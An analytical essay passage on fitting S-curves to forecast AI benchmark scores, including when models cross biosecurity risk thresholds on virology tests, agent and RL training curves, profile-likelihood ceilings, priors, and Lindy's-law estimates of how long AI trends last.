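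No developer has announced a VCT threshold that models have yet to reach. The table therefore gives two dates, one in the past for Anthropic's threshold of 22.1 percent and one in the future for an arbitrary 80 percent.

| Latest record | Released | Score | Growth in odds per year | Line crosses 22.1% | Line crosses 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | | | |
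| o1 | December 2024 | 35% | | | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 2.5-fold | March 2024 | January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | 1.8-fold | September 2023 | May 2028 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | 1.7-fold | July 2023 | October 2028 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 54% | 1.6-fold | July 2023 | December 2028 |

Adding three more models moved the 80 percent date almost two years later, and most of that shift came from adding Opus 4.5. The estimated date of crossing 22.1 percent moved eight months earlier, because a flatter line reaches that threshold at an earlier date when extended backwards.

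The past date can be checked roughly against Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat the median virologist in February 2024. That is close to, but not quite the same as, scoring 22.1 percent on the whole test. The fit to three scores misses that date by a month, and the fit to all six misses it by seven months. More data made this estimate worse, presumably because the odds grew faster before 2025 than after, which a straight line can't represent.

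OpenAI's threshold for a slightly larger set of SecureBio's virology questions is 31 percent, roughly the score of the 80th-percentile expert. The last line in the table crosses that level in June 2024, 11 months after it crosses Anthropic's threshold. Choosing which experts to match therefore changes the crossing date more than the last two refits do.

Fitting the ceiling to the same scores, instead of fixing it, gives a much more misleading result. In November 2025, a logistic curve through the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3 and Opus 4.5 would have levelled off at 49 percent, one point above the record. GPT-5.5 passed that ceiling five months later. A curve through the scores of o3, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol has no ceiling.

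The right ceiling may also not be 100 percent. SecureBio noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key, and the key may be wrong on some of them. Fixing the ceiling at 90 percent moves the last projection for reaching 80 percent from December 2028 to July 2029.

The six scores are not fully comparable either. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 came out in the same month as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 56 percent on Anthropic's older version of the test and 59 percent on an updated one. Using Mythos 5 instead of Sol as the last record would bring the 80 percent date forward to September 2028 with the older version and June 2028 with the newer. The update also reversed the order of Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, which scored 59 percent on the older version and 55 percent on the newer. Anthropic reasonably does not consider these differences meaningful for risk,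 but they are as large as the gains between successive records.

Future scores will be even harder to add. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a revised VCT from July 2026 with 279 questions, 43 fewer than before. The number of text-only questions rose from 101 to 107, so SecureBio must have added or changed some questions as well as deleting others. To continue the old series, someone would have to run the older models on the new version.

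### Thresholds still ahead

A forecast would still be useful for ProtocolQA, because no OpenAI model has reached the 54 percent threshold. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.3 points lower than GPT-5.3-Codex, and a line through those two scores never reaches 54. The test has 108 questions, which gives each score a standard error of almost 5 points, so the two results are compatible with either steady progress or none. The threshold is also uncertain, because it is the 80th percentile of scores from only 19 scientists and so depends on how well about four of them did.

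It can be hard to tell even which half of the curve the scores are on, as with TroubleshootingBench. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI suggests that the test may be saturated and the difference may be noise. If the test is saturated at 48 percent, its effective ceiling is about half the nominal one and the midpoint was near 25 percent. If the dip is only noise, the ceiling could still be 100 percent and the midpoint could be just above these scores.

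OpenAI also has tests for a higher risk level, which it calls Critical. They measure skill in biological design, and models have not yet reached any of the three thresholds.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which proteins bind a target | 30% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Designing DNA better than a free program does | 90% | 12.8% | 13.8% | 16.5% | 13.7% |
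| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble (correlation) | 0.600 | | 0.528 | | 0.529 |

Only two of the protein scores are records, 3.5 and 7.6 percent. An S-curve with a fixed ceiling, fitted to those two scores, reaches 30 percent after two more intervals as long as the one between them. A forecaster could get a date from this curve, but two models released between the record-setting ones scored almost zero, so the rise may be little more than chance. The newest model scored below the record on the DNA test. The third score is a correlation, not a share of tasks solved, and has barely changed.

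### Do the scores measure danger?

Ho and Berg argue that low scores on biology tests are reassuring but high scores are ambiguous. Written questions don't test manual skill, and the answers are weak evidence of whether someone could obtain a laboratory and equipment. SecureBio itself says the VCT does not measure hazardousness as such.

A small trial by Reflection AI, which makes models that anyone can download, gives the objection some support. It gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a plan for a dangerous virology project with the help of an AI model. Half used Reflection's Beam and half used Kimi K3. Both models score about 30 points above expert virologists on the VCT's text-only questions, yet 17 of the 20 plans scored zero. The trial was too small to rule out that such models help some novices, and one Kimi user did far better than the rest. But it does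 show that novices may be unable to use a model's answers even when those answers are expert-level.

Developers still use test results to decide when to add safeguards. Anthropic counts a VCT score at or above the expert average as notable. It also cited its automated biology tests to support its view that Mythos 5.1 may be able to help people with basic training make known weapons. In May 2025 it put stricter protections in place for Claude Opus 4, mainly because of the model's biological abilities. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model was dangerous, though it had not shown that it was. Ho and Berg think the decision was largely justified, despite their doubts about the tests.

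Under a precautionary rule like this, a crossing date can matter even if the score is a poor measure of danger, because after that date a developer can no longer use the score as reassurance. For the VCT, the crossing date had already passed when the test was created.

For its next threshold, which concerns novel weapons, Anthropic relies much more on human judgement. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of it, mainly because experts found the model's ideas unoriginal and its strategic judgement poor. *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees with the conclusion but objects that it may depend on fewer than ten experts, and calls for new automated tests. Until several models have taken such tests, forecasters will have few scores to use in fitting a curve for this threshold.

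## What can a forecaster report before the midpoint?

S-curve forecasts have worked when at least some of four conditions held. With many precise scores, chance errors average out, and the forecaster can measure even a slight bend in the curve. Scores from past the midpoint include the slowdown, so the forecaster doesn't have to infer it from early growth. If the ceiling comes from a separate source, like Hubbert's estimate of total US oil, the forecaster only has to estimate the growth rate and the date of the midpoint. And if similar curves have already leveled off, the forecaster can use their steepness and estimate the rest from the new scores. Two recent AI studies forecast fairly well with S-curves, and both relied heavily on data from past the midpoint.

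### An agent's twelfth hour

The benchmark EdgeBench gives an AI agent at least 12 hours to work on a task, such as a software project or a mathematical proof, and records its best score so far. The time axis is hours of work instead of release dates. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, predicted 12-hour scores from the scores at 2 and 4 hours, for 252 combinations of a model and a task. One of their two curves is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time:

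S(t) = L / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling L, and β is the steepness. Two scores can't determine L, t_mid and β, so the fit used a typical steepness from other tasks in the same category and penalised curves that departed from it. The second curve models repeated attempts with diminishing gains. It has no midpoint, and its fit used a typical ratio between the ceiling and the 4-hour score.

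Over the 248 combinations with scores above zero, the median error at 12 hours was 10.9 percent of the actual score for the S-curve and 10.7 percent for the other curve. Each curve came within 10 percent of the actual score about half the time.

Most of the rise was over before the first observation. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), five models' average scores over all 134 tasks had already reached 70 to 76 percent of their 12-hour values at 2 hours. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), which used 49 of the tasks, a single agent reached half its fitted ceiling after 18 minutes. Liu and colleagues also don't compare their curves with the simplest forecast, that the score stays at its 4-hour value. For the five averages, that forecast would have been 11 to 19 percent too low. The curves may have added little, although errors in averages are not directly comparable with errors on single tasks.

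Average scores are much easier to predict than scores on single tasks, which often advance in jumps that averaging over 134 tasks smooths out. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 at 2 hours, 45.7 at 4 and 49.8 at 8. These times are equally spaced in logarithms, so the formula for three scores applies. It gives a ceiling of 54.3, a midpoint at about 50 minutes and a 12-hour score of 51.3, which is exactly what the model got. The choice of curve hardly mattered. *EdgeBench* compares four S-curves, and their typical errors were all about 0.4 points.

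Borrowing a rate works only if the curves are alike. Even on EdgeBench, where the same models worked on related tasks under the same conditions, no ceiling was consistent with both the borrowed steepness and the growth between 2 and 4 hours in 53 of the 252 cases. The fit produced a number in those cases only because the steepness was allowed to change. Tests of successive AI models differ far more. In the earlier sections' fits to real scores, the odds grew about 1.6-fold a year on the virology test, 4.4-fold on Cybench and 5.8-fold on SWE-bench Verified. A model series starting at 19 percent would take 19 months to reach 80 percent at the fastest of these rates and six years at the slowest.

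### The ceiling of a training run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted S-curves to reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. They measured the pass rate on 1,000 maths problems held out of training and plotted it against computing time in GPU-hours. The curve has the same form as the EdgeBench curve, except that it starts from the model's initial pass rate instead of zero.

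The largest run lasted 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half had a ceiling of 64.5 percent, and the second half followed the curve closely. The fitted parameters show how much of its total gain each model had made by the end of the fitted data.

| Run | Midpoint, GPU-hours | Fit ended at | Share of gain by then | Run checked to | Share of gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, standard batch | 2,542 | 8,000 | 90% | 16,000 | 97% |
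| Larger model | 4,242 | 16,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 98% |
| Small model, large batch | 10,909 | 50,000 | 93% | 100,000 | 98% |

All three fits ended at three to five times the midpoint, so the extrapolations covered only the last few percent of the gain. Khatri and colleagues checked how stable the ceiling was by starting the large-batch fit at 0, 1,500 or 5,000 GPU-hours, and each fit gave a ceiling of 64.5 percent. They didn't report how early a fit could end and still give that ceiling, so their results are no evidence that a fit using only data from before the midpoint would work.

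Other conditions also favored an accurate fit. The largest fit used about 75 scores, each based on 16 answers to every problem, so random variation in the answers added less than half a point of error. The fitting program searched only for ceilings between 45 and 80 percent. Even so, the choice of curve mattered. A power law, which has no midpoint, gave a ceiling of 100 percent when fitted from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and 74 percent when fitted from 5,000 to 50,000.

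A single training run also keeps its method fixed, and changing the method can move the ceiling. In one comparison, the researchers raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent by using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model. Each point in a frontier series comes from a different model, usually trained with a different method, so the ceiling may move from one point to the next.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests the S-curve against a straight line in the logarithm of compute. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the range used for fitting. The researchers then extended two training runs to almost twice the compute. The run on maths alone followed the straight line more closely, but the run on maths and code began to flatten, as the S-curve predicted. Predictions were more reliable for maths tests than for coding and planning tests.

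### Every ceiling that fits

A forecaster can use the invented scores of 5, 10 and 19 percent to rule out some ceilings, even though the scores are few, imprecise and all from below the midpoint. The method is to plot a profile likelihood, which *A practical guide for the generation of model-based virtual clinical trials* describes. The likelihood of a curve is the probability of getting the observed scores if that curve is right. Here, the forecaster fixes the ceiling at some value, finds the growth rate and midpoint that give the highest likelihood, and records that likelihood. Repeating this for many ceilings and plotting the results gives the profile.

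A 95 percent interval contains every ceiling whose log-likelihood is within about 1.92 of the best, according to *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates*. If the error in each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the log-likelihood falls by half the sum of the squared misses, so the cut-off is a sum of 3.84.

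| Ceiling | Sum of squared misses | Score six months after third model | Months from third model to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 (ruled out) | 20% | never |
| 25% | 1.5 | 23% | never |
| 30% | 0.6 | 25% | never |
| 50% | 0.06 | 30% | never |
| 80% | 0.003 | 32% | never |
| 90% | 0.001 | 33% | 27 |
| 100% | 0 | 33% | 23 |
| none | 0.03 | 37% | 13 |

The scores rule out only ceilings below about 21 percent. *An in-silico analysis of experimental designs to study ventricular function*, a paper on models of the heart, calls a parameter practically non-identifiable if its profile is flat on only one side, and notes that more data could fix this. The forecaster should report the ceiling as "not determined, but above about 21 percent" and should not present the best-fitting value of 100 percent as a finding, because a ceiling of 50 percent fits almost as well.

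Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating any ceiling fitted before the midpoint as a lower bound, since such fits tend to come out too low. However, a ceiling fitted to noisy scores can also be too high. The profile gives a lower limit with a stated confidence level, though the limit depends on the logistic shape and the size of the errors.

### Stating the assumptions

To turn the profile into a probability of reaching 80 percent, a forecaster needs a prior, a judgement of how likely each ceiling was before any scores came in. Suppose the forecaster considers every ceiling from 20 to 100 percent equally likely. This prior gives a 75 percent chance that the ceiling is 80 percent or lower, so that no model ever scores above 80 percent. Weighting each ceiling by how well its best curve fits the three scores lowers that chance only to about 72 percent.

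Someone who has checked the tasks and trusts at least nine in ten of them would put the chance near zero. Almost all of the difference between 72 percent and zero comes from the prior, so a forecast reported without its prior leaves out most of its basis. Sandberg and colleagues mention a prior for someone who knows nothing about the scale of the ceiling. Under that prior, the best guess for the ceiling is twice the latest score, here 38 percent, and there is a 76 percent chance that the ceiling is at or below 80. For a pass rate, knowledge of the tasks is a much better guide than this prior.

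The shape of the curve is another assumption. With the ceiling fixed at 100 percent, the forecaster can fit the four curves from earlier (complementary log-log, logistic, probit and Gompertz) and publish all the results. The last column below adds chance error, running from the bottom of the lowest curve's 95 percent interval to the top of the highest curve's, again with a standard error of one point for each score.

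| Quantity | Best estimates from the four curves | Range including chance error |
|---|---|---|
| Score six months after third model | 29 to 35% | 24 to 42% |
| Months from third model to 50% | 10 to 18 | 7 to 23 |
| Months from third model to 80% | 17 to 41 | 13 to 51 |

A fair summary for 80 percent would be "13 to 51 months if every task is solvable, possibly later or never if many are not". On a 40-task test, where the errors are several times as large, all the ranges would be much wider. Averaging the four curves, much as epidemic forecasters combine their models, would give a single date, but readers also need to see how far apart the curves are and what the confidence level is. Modis points out that a forecast error of plus or minus 10 percent usually refers to 68 percent confidence, which makes it less impressive than it sounds.

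The near-term figures are the most useful part of an early forecast. The three scores have roughly doubled every six months, and a forecaster can report this rate without knowing the ceiling. The next score also depends little on the ceiling. For ceilings between 50 and 100 percent, the best-fitting logistic curves predict a next score of 30 to 33 percent, but their forecasts for when scores will reach 80 percent range from 23 months to never.

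### Keeping score

A forecaster should publish each refit beside the earlier ones, with the date, the scores used, the test setup and the threshold, so readers can see how far the crossing date has moved. The forecaster should also check old predictions against what happened. Predictions of the next score are the easiest to check because that score comes out within months.

The seven record scores on the Cybench leaderboard allow a small test. For each record from the fourth on, the table gives the score predicted by a straight line fitted to the logits of all earlier records. It also gives the previous record, which a forecaster who expected no change would have predicted.

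| Next record | Predicted by the line, tasks of 40 | Previous record | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 19 | 7 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 19 | 15 | 22 |

The line came within about three tasks on three of the four records. It missed o3-mini by ten tasks because it extended four months of fast progress over the next seven months. The line's average error was about four tasks, hardly better than predicting no change, even though a new record is by definition higher than the last. The test also used each record's actual release date, which a real forecaster would have had to guess. Next-score forecasts are worth making, but a forecaster shouldn't use a few months of scores to forecast more than about six months ahead.

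A forecast on an unbounded ability scale, such as METR's time horizon, doesn't need a ceiling. Forecasters can still impose one, as happened in the failed S-curve fit to those horizons. The growth rate remains uncertain, and an error in it compounds as the forecast extends further ahead.

### A default for the ignorant

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander proposes Lindy's law as the default for people who treat AI as a black box, under which a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, seven years before the essay, and gives a 22 percent chance that the trend will end within two more years.

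The figure follows from an assumption associated with the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. The fraction f of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and its total life is 7/f years. The trend lasts at least s more years if f is no greater than 7/(7 + s), so

P(at least s more years) = 7 / (7 + s)

The probability that the remaining life exceeds s years is 7/(7 + s). For two years this is 7/9, or 78 percent, which leaves a 22 percent chance of an earlier end. The median remaining life is seven years, because the probability falls to one half at s = 7. The mean equals the area under the curve 7/(7 + s), which is infinite because the curve falls so slowly.

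"On average" is therefore wrong if it refers to the mean. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, instead assumes that the mean remaining life is finite and proportional to age. If that mean equals the current age of 7 years, the probability of surviving another s years is (7/(7 + s))². The chance of an end within two years is then 40 percent, and the median remaining life is 2.9 years.

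Data on real lifetimes give the rule some support. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* compares it with the runs of Broadway and off-Broadway shows. The distribution of run lengths doesn't match Gott's prior well overall, but past the most common length, and excluding a few very long runs, it falls off at nearly the rate the formula implies. Using the slope fitted to the shows would change the 22 percent to 16 percent. AI trends may not end at a rate similar to that of shows, though, and Alexander admits to not knowing what the distribution means for AI.

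The starting date makes a larger difference. Alexander also mentions 2017 as a possible start, which would lower the chance that the trend ends within two years to 18 percent. Starting with the first reasoning models in September 2024 would raise it to about 55 percent. The later date is defensible because Alexander's version of the rule counts the time since the trend last changed shape, and METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before.

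The forecaster faces the same choice of starting date with a single test. In the example, the logistic curve reaches 80 percent 23 months after the third model. The rule gives a 79 percent chance that the trend lasts that long if the forecaster counts from 2019, but only 34 percent if the forecaster counts from the first of the three scores, 12 months before the third. The rule predicts only how long a trend will last, so the forecaster still needs a growth rate, and a ceiling if the measure has one, to predict when models will reach a given score.

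The most serious objection is that hardly anyone is as ignorant as the rule assumes. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* similarly argues that the best available estimate of the risks to human survival should replace a vague prior. For AI, people know something about computing power, training data and spending. Suppose progress depends on spending that doubles every year, and investors can afford three more doublings. That suggests a slowdown in about three years, whether the trend began in 2017 or 2024. New data centres take years to plan and build, so forecasters can already see part of the future supply of computing power.

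Alexander also prefers to model the causes. One of the essay's examples is the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines. An engineer could have estimated the maximum speed of the last generation, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next one.

Models of what drives AI progress also have large gaps. Alexander notes that researchers keep finding ways around shortages of training data, and that nobody knows why scaling works or whether it might stop. A forecaster can still include the known limits on money, chips and data in a model and give the unknown limits a wide range. If the forecast fails, others can check which input was wrong, whereas the only input to revise in a failed Lindy forecast is the starting date.
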